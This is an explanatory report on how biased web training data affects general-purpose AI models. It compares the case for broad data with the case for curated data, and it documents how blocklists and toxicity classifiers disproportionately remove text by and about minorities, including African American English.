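# Broad training data and bias mitigation in general-purpose AI models

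## What is biased training data, and at what stages can bias be reduced?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and sound, and are used for many tasks, such as answering questions, summarising documents or writing code. Much of this material comes from the public web, which contains slurs, stereotypes and far more text about some groups of people than about others. A model can pick up all of this. Training data is biased when it leads a model to portray or treat social groups in systematically different ways. Bias mitigation means reducing those differences. Developers can change what goes into training, correct the model afterwards, or leave the correction to whoever puts the model to use.

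### How a general-purpose model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by international experts, divides the development and deployment of general-purpose AI into six stages: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring after release. The stages overlap, and different organisations sometimes carry them out.

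Outsiders know little about how most of the leading models go through these stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, is an exception: with its Olmo 3 language models it released the data and the code as well as the finished product. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Simple rules threw out addresses known for spam or adult content, pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and pages without English text. That left 38.8 billion documents, and deleting duplicates brought the number down to 9.7 billion. Classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, then assigned each page to one of 24 topics and graded its quality by its resemblance to a sample of explanations and chatbot conversations. The team added scientific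 papers, computer code and mathematics, and ended with 5.93 trillion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

Commercial developers outline similar steps. OpenAI describes its public datasets as "global in scope" and multilingual in its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, and lists quality filtering, removal of duplicates and safety filtering before training. Its equivalent summary for GPT-5.5 lists Common Crawl as a source. Anthropic (2026) states that the crawlers used to gather web data for Claude Opus 5 may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data".

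Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A language model learns to predict each next token in the training data, while a learning algorithm reduces its errors by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained in how to behave. In post-training, developers teach it how to behave by showing it examples of good answers, and then rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

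Training a base model takes much more computing time than post-training. Ettinger and colleagues took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips to produce the larger of their original reasoning models, with about 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. A developer who discovers a bias in a finished model therefore has a strong reason to try more post-training rather than retrain the base model.

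Developers turn models into products by building them into larger systems. The Safety Report gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A system may also include a guardrail, a separate model or rule that screens inputs and outputs while the system is in use. Deployment makes the system available to users, and developers continue to collect feedback and update it.

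### Coverage, toxicity and bias

Coverage is how much of the range of human language, groups, places and viewpoints a training set contains. Size is a poor guide to coverage. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model with 20.7 trillion tokens of training data, more than three times Olmo 3's total, but its developers kept web pages only if they were in English or Chinese. Coverage also depends on decisions unrelated to offensive content. The Olmo team raised the share of science and software pages in its mix because small test models scored better that way, which left a smaller share for other material.

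Toxicity is rude, hateful or abusive language. Because nobody can read billions of pages, researchers usually score it with an automatic classifier. For years the standard choice was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion, a definition that *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines at length. This is broader than hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Swearing at a referee, for example, is toxic but usually doesn't target a social group.

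Concern about toxicity in training data grew out of experiments with base models. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split sentences from the web in half, gave the first halves to five language models and generated 25 continuations for each. Even when the Perspective toxicity classifier scored the first half as harmless, GPT-3 had about an even chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in the 25. They also found toxic text in the web data used to train several such models, and concluded that models acquire toxicity from pretraining data.

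Bias is a systematic difference in how a model portrays or treats social groups. It overlaps with toxicity, since a racist insult is both, but each also occurs without the other. "She is so warm with people that she would be happier in reception than in management" is a polite sentence that carries a stereotype about women and work. If a man writes that a stranger on the bus shouted a racial slur at him, and he spells out the slur, his sentence contains highly offensive language but is testimony about racism he experienced.

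Both cases are common enough to cause trouble. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) draws on scholarship that describes much modern racism as disguised and subtle, and cites reports that Facebook and Nextdoor removed Black users' posts about their own experiences of racism. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective made errors in both directions. It scored "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests, over-flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs, and missed implied hatred. It also scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A low toxicity score is thus weak evidence that a text is fair, and a text may score high only because it names a minority.

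### Representational and allocational harm

Researchers have used the word "bias" for so many things that it can obscure the harm involved. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and sorted them by the harm each cited as its motivation and the harm its methods addressed. The review used an existing distinction between representational and allocational harm. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups.

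Blodgett and colleagues found a large mismatch between the harms that papers gave as motives and the harms their techniques addressed. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four offered a technique for measuring or reducing it. Stereotyping was a motive in 50 papers and the target of a technique in 58. Many papers justified their work on stereotypes by citing a hypothetical later injustice, typically in résumé filtering, that they did not measure. Blodgett and colleagues argued that representational harms such as stereotyping matter in their own right, because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place, and that researchers should say plainly who suffers from a given behaviour and how.

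The survey predates today's chatbots, but the difficulty it describes remains. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that researchers rarely benchmark real-world disparities that result from generated text. It proposes an easier substitute called capability fairness, under which a model should perform a task equally well for different groups, or differ only for a good reason. The link between such tests and real decisions is an expectation, and there is reason to doubt that it is close. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, report that earlier studies found only a limited correlation between tests of a model's preference for stereotyped sentences and tests of its behaviour on a task.

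A toxicity classifier can miss bias in a model's output. Suppose a company asks a general-purpose model to rank 300 applicants for an accountant's post, and the model returns a numbered list with a courteous sentence about each one. The classifier would flag nothing. If applicants with names common in one ethnic group rank lower than others with the same qualifications, the harm is allocational, because they lose a chance at a job. If the sentences call the men decisive and the women supportive when their records are similar, the harm is representational, even if the ranking itself is unbiased. To find the first problem, someone has to swap the names, leave the rest of each application unchanged and compare the rankings.

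### How bias gets into the data, and what a filter can reach

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) takes a list of representational harms from the scholar Kate Crawford. The list includes stereotyping, under-representation and denigration, each of which has a counterpart in training data.

Denigration corresponds to hateful content, meaning pages that insult or threaten a group. A data filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents to remove before training. It can address denigration more directly than other kinds of bias because the hateful content is in particular documents, which the filter can remove if it recognises them.

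Stereotyped associations are harder to filter out because they come from the statistics of ordinary text. Across millions of unobjectionable sentences, nurses are mostly "she" and engineers mostly "he". A filter might remove a page arguing that women make bad engineers, but it would have no reason to remove a news story about an engineer who happens to be a man.

The remaining problem is an unequal amount or quality of text about different groups. Trhlik and colleagues counted keywords in two collections of text. The first was the BabyLM corpus, which has about 100 million words and includes speech to children, books and subtitles. The second was a close copy of the Wikipedia and book text used to train BERT, an early language model from Google. They also used classifiers to estimate how many sentences in each collection were toxic.

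| Measure | BabyLM corpus | BERT corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | 3.12% | 0.95% |
| Male terms | 2.07% | 1.83% |
| Female terms | 1.03% | 1.30% |
| Christian terms | 0.034% | 0.065% |
| Jewish terms | 0.008% | 0.007% |

The BERT corpus has less than a third of the toxicity of the BabyLM corpus. It is also better balanced between men and women, though still uneven. But it is less balanced on religion, with Christian terms outnumbering Jewish ones by about nine to one, compared with about four to one in the BabyLM corpus. Two corpora are too few to establish a general rule, and keyword counts don't capture what the sentences mean. Equal counts may also be the wrong target for groups of very different size. Still, these figures suggest that toxicity is a poor proxy for imbalance.

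A filter cannot supply missing text. It could in principle balance the amount of text about each group by deleting text about the larger groups, but this would discard a lot of data, and a filter that wrongly flags what minorities write will make the imbalance worse. A group that appears often in the data may also be poorly represented, because almost all of the text about it was written by other people.

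In the hiring case, all of this could happen at once. Hostile pages about an ethnic group and millions of unremarkable pages in which people with names common in that group hold other kinds of jobs might both lower the ranking of applicants with those names. The model could also rank an applicant lower simply because it has little information about their university, which the English-language web barely mentions.

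### Three places to intervene

Trhlik and colleagues sort remedies for bias into three groups: those that change the data or the pretraining, those that retrain an existing model, and those that leave the model intact and adjust its internal representations. Sorting remedies by who can apply them gives slightly different groups.

| Place | What changes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The collection itself, before pretraining: developers remove, add, label or rewrite text | The model's developer |
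| Model | The weights, through post-training on examples, ratings or rules | The developer, and anyone able to retrain a model with downloadable weights |
| Deployment | Instructions, guardrails, human checks, and steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it runs | Mainly the organisation that uses the system, within the limits of the access it has |

To reduce bias in how a model ranks accountants' job applications, a developer could delete racist forums from the web crawl before pretraining. It could also post-train the base model on pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and reward it for scoring them alike. The employer can do neither if it rents access to a closed model, but it can remove names from the applications before the model receives them. Schools, clubs and home addresses may still reveal an applicant's background. The employer can also compare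 the results across groups before inviting anyone to interview.

### Why "general-purpose" makes the choice harder

The builder of a dedicated hiring tool can choose data on past applications, decide what fair treatment means in hiring, and test for it. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single use to design for when it assembles the training data. The Safety Report gives the example of a company whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's system. The same underlying model might also rank job applicants, moderate a forum and help a novelist.

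Those uses require different things from a model. The forum's moderators need it to recognise slurs, including new and obscure ones. The novelist may want it to write a convincing bigot for a story set in the 1950s. The employer needs neither, and wants an applicant's name to have no effect on the output. Filtering data before pretraining applies one decision to all of these uses, years before some of the products exist.

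This gives data choices unusual reach. Ettinger and colleagues built three kinds of Olmo 3 model, for step-by-step reasoning, direct answers and research on reinforcement learning, from the same base models, so all three started without whatever the English-only rule had excluded. A good correction to the base models would carry over in the same way, even to products whose makers never test for bias. The provider, the organisation that develops a model or system, can make that correction but cannot foresee every use. The deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, knows the specific use, such as hiring accountants, but usually has no say over the training data.

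## Who argues for broad data, who for curated data, and why?

A provider's choice of training data affects every product built on the model, and people disagree sharply about how to make that choice. Supporters of broad data would keep most offensive text and correct the model after pretraining, while supporters of curated data would select or filter the text first. Others think bias depends so much on how people use a model that most mitigation should happen at the point of use. Many developers combine these approaches, and hardly any train on unfiltered web text.

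### What developers already remove

Data described as "unfiltered" has usually passed through several filters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built its FineWeb collection from pages that Common Crawl gathered between 2013 and 2024. Its *FineWeb Datasheet* lists much the same steps as the Olmo team took. Hugging Face tried to reduce sexual and toxic content by blocking web addresses, but it acknowledges that a significant number of toxic documents remain.

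Developers of finished models describe similar steps. The entries below come from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), *Llama 2* (2023), the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | What its developers report removing before pretraining |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Erotic text, which they found with classifiers and a word list |
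| Llama 2 (2023) | Certain sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals |
| InternLM2 (2024) | Duplicates, low-quality text and unsafe text, starting from lists of about 13 million domains and 36,289 words |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Sites heavy in personal information, adult sites, and domains that rank as harmful under Meta's safety standards |
| Beam (2026) | Duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information |
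| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Duplicates, low-quality and unsafe text, some personal information, and illegal material |

These descriptions are short, and outsiders can rarely check them. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight kinds. Some developers, for example, took text only from trusted sources such as Wikipedia, while others used toxicity classifiers, word lists or site blocklists. For ten models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, they found no mention of such a method. They also put GPT-4 in this group, although OpenAI did report removing erotic text, so being in the group is not a reliable sign that a model's developer did no filtering.

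Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that developers disclose less about data filtering than they used to. Some earlier teams released both filtered and unfiltered versions of their data, which let others examine what had been removed. More recent reports often cover filtering in a sentence or two.

### The case for broad data

Meta gave the clearest defence of keeping toxic text when it released Llama 2, a family of language models with downloadable weights, in July 2023. Its researchers left out sites with personal information but did no other filtering, and the *Llama 2* paper gives three reasons for not filtering further.

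Some advocates of broad data wanted models to be useful for more tasks, such as hate-speech classification. A model trained on few examples of slurs or racist arguments may be bad at recognising them, which would make it a poor basis for a moderation tool.

They also wanted to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", the disproportionate removal of text by or about a group. This can happen when a filter removes text containing words that are common in abuse but that members of the group also use when writing about themselves.

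Their last argument was that a model which has seen toxic text needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour during post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) examines a related claim by experiment.

The researchers accepted that Llama 2 models "should be used carefully and deployed only after significant safety tuning", so their argument relies on somebody doing that tuning. Meta tuned its own chat version but could not ensure that everyone who downloaded the base model would do the same.

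They also estimated how much toxic text they had kept. A classifier gave about 0.2% of the English documents a toxicity likelihood of 0.5 or more. This suggests that keeping or removing toxic text would make little difference, but the method probably undercounts it. The team scored each line separately and averaged the results, so a long page with a few vicious lines would get a low score.

Meta's practice changed within a year. The Llama 3 filters exclude whole domains that Meta ranks as harmful under its standards, though toxic comments on ordinary sites could still get through. For Muse Spark, a 2026 model, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" among its methods. In an article about the model, Meta describes protections at every stage, beginning with filters on the training data. Meta no longer fully follows the argument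 it made in 2023, though these changes do not refute it.

A newer argument for broad data is that it can improve performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on a pool of Common Crawl text with models trained on filtered versions, several of which kept between 13% and about half of the text. Models trained on the full pool predicted text best once they were large enough and had trained for long enough. If that holds for much larger models, developers who filter for quality may be throwing away useful text. But prediction error doesn't directly measure how a model portrays or treats people, so supporters of broad data would need other evidence about bias.

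Developers now tend to say that their training data is both broad and filtered. OpenAI filters the training data for GPT-6 Astra and says it aims for broad "topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". The two aims are compatible if the filters remove little that adds to coverage.

### The case for curated data

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for curation. It argues that a very large dataset is not necessarily varied, because each step from the people who write the text to the finished dataset favours dominant views.

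Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in rich countries write more of the web. Some sources draw on an even narrower group. OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links from Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that between 8.8% and 15% are women or girls.

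Harassment then drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite research on Twitter users who received death threats and had their accounts suspended, while the accounts that threatened them stayed up. People who leave for smaller sites may drop out of the data, because crawlers find pages by following links. The paper's example is a community of older people whose blogs about age discrimination attract few links.

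Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The developers of C4, a widely used web dataset, discarded every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, mostly related to sex. Bender and colleagues pointed out that the list includes "twink", a word gay men use about themselves, so the filter would weaken the influence of sites that LGBTQ people built for each other.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that web text over-represents white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views relative to how common they are in the population. The evidence is indirect because it covers who writes online and whose pages are kept in datasets, not how often the views themselves appear. Some of the figures also describe American users a decade ago. It is still plausible that uneven participation and filtering skew the text this way, and a larger crawl would not fix that if the additional pages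 came from the same kinds of people.

Bender and colleagues thus share Meta's worry about erasure, but instead of keeping everything, they would have developers choose what to include, seek out communities under-represented on the web, and collect only as much text as they can document. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra, far more than people could document closely. Taken literally, the proposal would mean much smaller datasets and probably weaker models.

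More recent defenders of curation want to keep training sets large and automate the judgement of what belongs in them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) assumes that a safe model needs safe pretraining data, but criticises crude filters because they can remove informative text. The researchers had two language models grade a sample of web pages on five levels of risk, then trained smaller classifiers that needed less compute to grade pages at the scale of a full training set. Because a history of lynching and a page celebrating it may share much of their vocabulary, a word list cannot tell them apart, but a classifier that considers the whole passage might.

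The *InternLM2 Technical Report*, which describes a Chinese language model, argues for filtering out toxic and pornographic text because such text can harm a model's performance and make unsafe output more likely.

"Curation" can therefore mean adding missing perspectives or removing dangerous text. Someone could consistently support adding the perspectives but oppose removing the text, and Bender and colleagues come close to that view.

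### The case for correction at the point of use

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety document, says the company does most of its effective testing and mitigation after pretraining because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that simple filters cannot remove everything undesirable because whether text is harmful often depends on context.

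The argument for leaving correction to the point of use is that fairness depends on the use, and the provider cannot foresee every use. On this view, nobody upstream can settle what is fair, so the deployer has to decide.

Some providers write this division of labour into their documents. In its model card for Llama 4, Meta tells developers to carry out safety testing and tuning "tailored to their specific applications of the model". ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, quotes this instruction and notes that the card sets no minimum standard for the tests. A recruitment firm that tests carelessly could therefore decide that it had done enough.

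The premise about context is hard to dispute, and Bender and colleagues also hold that any measurement of bias must relate to a particular social setting. But the premise doesn't imply that the provider should do nothing, because a provider that cannot settle every case can still make the deployer's job easier or harder. OpenAI itself describes data filters as an additional layer of defence. The stronger claim, that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses, needs a separate argument that such fairness is impossible.

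### Disagreements about facts

Experiments could resolve much of this dispute. Meta's argument from erasure depends on filters removing text by and about minorities at a higher rate than other text. If better classifiers avoided this, the objection would be much weaker, though the need for models that recognise hate speech would remain. The argument from easier correction depends on safety tuning reliably changing the model's behaviour. If tuning only hides what the model learned in pretraining, the case for screening the data is stronger.

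Supporters of filtering also make a factual assumption, which is that removing toxic text makes a model treat people more equally.

Other parts of the dispute would survive even if everyone agreed on the results.

### Should a model mirror the world or improve on it?

The web is a distorted record of the world, which weakens an argument for broad data that a model should reflect the world as it is, including the ugly parts. *Llama 2* reports that 51% of the documents with gendered pronouns in Meta's English data contained "he" or a related form, while 28% contained "she" or a related form. Women are about half of humanity, so anyone who wants a model to reflect the world accurately has a reason to change those proportions. Bender and colleagues likewise object to treating web text as representative of all of humanity.

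Broad data also reflects the past. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors revised articles about earlier police shootings and connected them with new ones. Bender and colleagues use this case to introduce "value-lock", the risk that a model fixes older attitudes in place because its training data predates a change in society. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. Their doubt is less convincing now, because OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the European market in September 2026 with some training data from the previous month. But recent text is still a small part of a collection that reaches back decades.

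A model meant to improve on the world must still describe it accurately. If a user asks what share of nurses are women, the model should give the true figure, even if a fairer society would have a different one. But if an employer asks it to rank nurses for a job, the applicants' sex should make no difference. Both sides could accept a model that reports the statistic accurately and doesn't apply it to individuals. Whether developers can achieve this in practice is an empirical question.

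Open-ended requests are harder because accuracy doesn't determine the right response. Suppose five in six engineers in some country are men, and people there ask a model for thousands of short stories about engineers. The model could make five in six of the fictional engineers men, or half. The first choice repeats the existing pattern to readers, including girls thinking about careers, while the second presents a picture the developer prefers.

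People also disagree about what would count as an improvement. When Meta released Llama 4, it argued that leading chatbots lean left because of the text they learn from. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* quotes the company's aim "to remove bias from our AI models" and have Llama explain both sides of contentious issues. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* contrasted that aim with the biases that researchers had warned about for years. Both sides wanted less bias, but Meta meant political balance, while its critics were mainly concerned about minorities. A change that addresses one concern might not help with the other, or might make it worse.

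### Who may decide what is removed?

At present, the people who decide what to filter out are mostly the developer's staff and whoever wrote the word list or trained the classifier they use. Few of them represent the groups that a filter affects.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences from Common Crawl, considering both the harm of removing each one and the harm of keeping it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that data filters had flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence, flagged by automated systems, that praised a drag queen character apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The figure is not an error rate for the web as a whole, because the panel was very small and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. But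 it shows that filters' decisions can differ greatly from those of people who weigh both harms.

Developers can let more people decide what goes into the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier recount that the organisers of BLOOM, an openly developed language model, held hackathons where communities of language-technology researchers drew up a list of sites to include. The participants were still specialists, however.

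Moving the decision to the point of use changes who makes it but doesn't make it more democratic. Meta based the categories of its guardrail, Llama Guard, on its own usage policy. Alibaba's equivalent, Qwen3Guard, has a category for politically sensitive topics. When Stranisci and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard on sentences that no data filter had flagged, that category accounted for 22.8% of its unsafe verdicts. A deployer that installs either guardrail also adopts the priorities of the company that built it.

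A developer that keeps all the available data is still making a decision, because it accepts the choices that platform moderators, search engines and crawlers have already made about what is available. Outsiders need to know which approach a developer takes before they can object to it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the research group AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), reported that even the published summaries were very hard to find.

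### Is it wrong to learn from hateful text if the outputs are clean?

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model called GPT-4chan on more than three million threads from a message board full of racist and sexist posts. He then used it to post over 30,000 messages there without revealing that a bot had written them. Hundreds of AI researchers and others condemned his use of the model, but allowed that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech to detect it.

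*GPT-4chan and the Rule of Law* (2025), a commentary on the legal news site JURIST, also objects to the training. It argues that Kilcher violated the EU's data protection law by taking the posts without their writers' knowledge or permission. The legal claim needs more support, because that law allows some uses of personal data without consent. The moral objection to taking posts without permission applies to any scraped text, including harmless text, so it gives no special reason to exclude hateful text.

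People targeted by hateful text might object to its use as training data, even if the model never repeats it. For example, a woman whose harassers posted her name and threats against her might reasonably not want a company to use those posts to build a product. But a filter that removed every page with such threats might also remove her own account of what happened, which she may want people to read. Respecting her wishes would require knowing who wrote each page and why, which a word list or toxicity score cannot determine.

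## What do data filters remove?

A data filter has to process billions of pages with little computation per page, so it usually uses only the words on a page, without information about who wrote them, for whom or in reply to what. The text it removes includes abuse, but also medical advice, political news, song lyrics and much of what minorities write about themselves.

### How common filters work

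The crudest method is a blocklist, which discards any page that contains a listed word, whatever the word means in context. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that the best-known list, which C4's developers used, began as a way to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Blocking a harmless word does little damage in autocomplete, but in a training set it removes every page that contains the word.

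Lists also differ in their targets. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two of them on web pages. The most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list, which C4 used, included "sex", "porn" and "nude". The most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of racist and misogynist terms, included "slave" and "married to", so a history of the slave trade or a wedding notice could match.

A toxicity classifier gives text a score, typically between 0 and 1, instead of looking for a match. To build one, developers have people label thousands of comments as toxic or harmless, and a learning algorithm then finds which words and combinations of words best predict the labels. Whoever builds the AI model's training set chooses a threshold and removes everything that scores above it.

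Lowering a toxicity filter's threshold to catch more abuse also removes more harmless sentences. Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council, a conference organiser, list the scores that a toxicity classifier gave to three harmless sentences. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today scored 0.82, a statement that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a definition of a Muslim scored 0.46. A threshold of 0.8 would remove only the festival announcement, a threshold of 0.5 would also remove the statement about transgender people, and a threshold of 0.4 would remove all three.

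Many toxicity classifiers work best on short comments, so filters also need a rule for scoring long pages. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers averaged the scores of each page's lines. When Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, they split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score, so one toxic passage could get a long page flagged.

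Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish text they consider good from ordinary web pages, not to detect toxicity. They then drop pages that don't resemble the good text enough. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two such classifiers using OpenAI's method for GPT-3. They trained each on 50,000 random web pages and 50,000 good examples, which came either from Wikipedia or from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

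These two classifiers selected for well-written text, but they were poor at removing harmful sentences. Both kept a larger share of the sentences that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged than of sentences overall. The Wikipedia version kept about 90% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, while the OpenWebText version kept 69% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences.

### Why harmless text can get a high toxicity score

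Toxicity classifiers learn from correlations, so if most of the labelled comments containing "gay" are insults, a classifier treats the word itself as evidence of toxicity and gives a high score to a harmless mention of a gay film festival. The Jigsaw slides attribute the problem to this imbalance and describe adding 4,620 harmless examples from Wikipedia to the original 127,820 to correct it. This can help with the identity words the developers think of.

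*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect with pairs of sentences. Perspective flagged "I identify as a black gay woman" but not "I identify as a straight white man". It also flagged an enthusiastic remark containing a swear word but missed a polite sentence praising Hitler.

Dialect also raises scores because the human labels are already skewed. Many Black Americans speak African American English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of this dialect were correlated with toxic labels in several widely used datasets, and that tweets in it were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect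 it was in.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets, so one careless labelling project cannot explain it. Annotators' views also contribute. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched the ratings of these higher-scoring annotators better than those of others.

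A classifier that has learned such associations is hard to repair. Zhou and colleagues trained one on about 86,000 labelled tweets, and it flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words. A training method designed to make it rely less on those words cut the figure to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

Correcting the labels reduced dialect bias more than filtering did. The researchers had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into a majority dialect, and relabelled a tweet as harmless if a classifier found the rewritten version harmless. They present this only as a proof of concept, and the new labels came from software rather than a speaker of the dialect.

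### How a filter can remove mostly harmless pages

A filter can classify most pages correctly even when most of the pages it removes are harmless. In an invented example, a crawl contains a million pages, of which 20,000 are about one minority group. Hateful pages make up 2% of both the pages about the group and the rest, and the filter catches 80% of the hateful pages in each set. But because the group's name raises a page's score, the filter wrongly removes 10% of the harmless pages about the group, compared with 2% of other harmless pages.

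| | Pages about the group | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Hateful pages | 400 | 19,600 |
| Hateful pages removed | 320 | 15,680 |
| Harmless pages removed | 1,960 | 19,208 |
| All pages removed | 2,280 (11.4%) | 34,888 (3.6%) |
| Harmless share of the removed pages | 86% | 55% |

The filter removes pages about the group at more than three times the rate of other pages, even though they are no more hateful. Most of the removed pages are harmless because harmless pages outnumber hateful ones 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate on harmless pages removes more pages than a good catch rate on hateful ones. For half of the group's removed pages to be hateful, the share of its harmless pages that the filter wrongly flags would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

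The filter lowers the hateful share of pages about the group from 2% to 0.45%. It also lowers the group's share of the whole collection from 2% to 1.84%. This second drop is small, but it would be larger if several filters with the same fault ran one after another.

Raising the threshold would remove fewer harmless pages but miss more hateful ones. If the filter then caught 60% of the hateful pages about the group and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would remove 240 hateful pages and 980 harmless ones. Four in five removals would still be mistakes, and 160 hateful pages would stay in the data instead of 80.

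### What the C4 blocklist removed

C4 is the best-documented historical case. Dodge and colleagues compared versions with and without the blocklist, both made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The blocklist reduced the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million, or by about 8%, but reduced the number of tokens by 21%. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, which is expected because a single listed word is enough to exclude a page.

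Researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, health, law and politics.

The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than documents that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and classed 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of this small sample was therefore text the list is meant to remove.

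The blocklist's effect varied even more by dialect. A program estimated which variety of American English each document most resembled, using census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those assigned to White-aligned English. In the finished dataset, 97.8% of the documents were assigned to White-aligned English and 0.07% to African American English.

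These percentages are uncertain because the program was trained on tweets and often misjudges web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked documents that the program had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the documents with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those with a probability of at least 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% therefore covers both dialect writing and other text with similar vocabulary.

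In a second test, Deas and colleagues used a different program to look for 17 grammatical constructions typical of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All of them were also less frequent after the blocklist had run. The missing "is" declined especially sharply, so the blocklist changed which features of the dialect a model would encounter most.

### Newer filters and African American English

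Developers have since moved towards filters based on classifiers and language models, and Deas and colleagues tested whether these treat the dialect better. They first estimated the share of documents containing the dialect in 12 open pretraining collections. Among the general-use collections, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% and was highest in RedPajama-v2, which had undergone relatively little filtering. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the educational pages from FineWeb, it was 0.0009%.

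They then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents in African American English and in the mainstream English associated with White Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to keep the mainstream documents. These included toxicity and quality filters and a program that detects English, which can penalise a page because its English is unfamiliar. The same unreliable dialect program had selected the sample, so some documents may have scored badly for other reasons, such as being lists of keywords.

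Two of the three filters that did not favour mainstream English used Wikipedia as their model of good text, although filters that reward encyclopaedic prose might be expected to remove informal writing. The details of how a team trains a filter may matter as much as the source it imitates.

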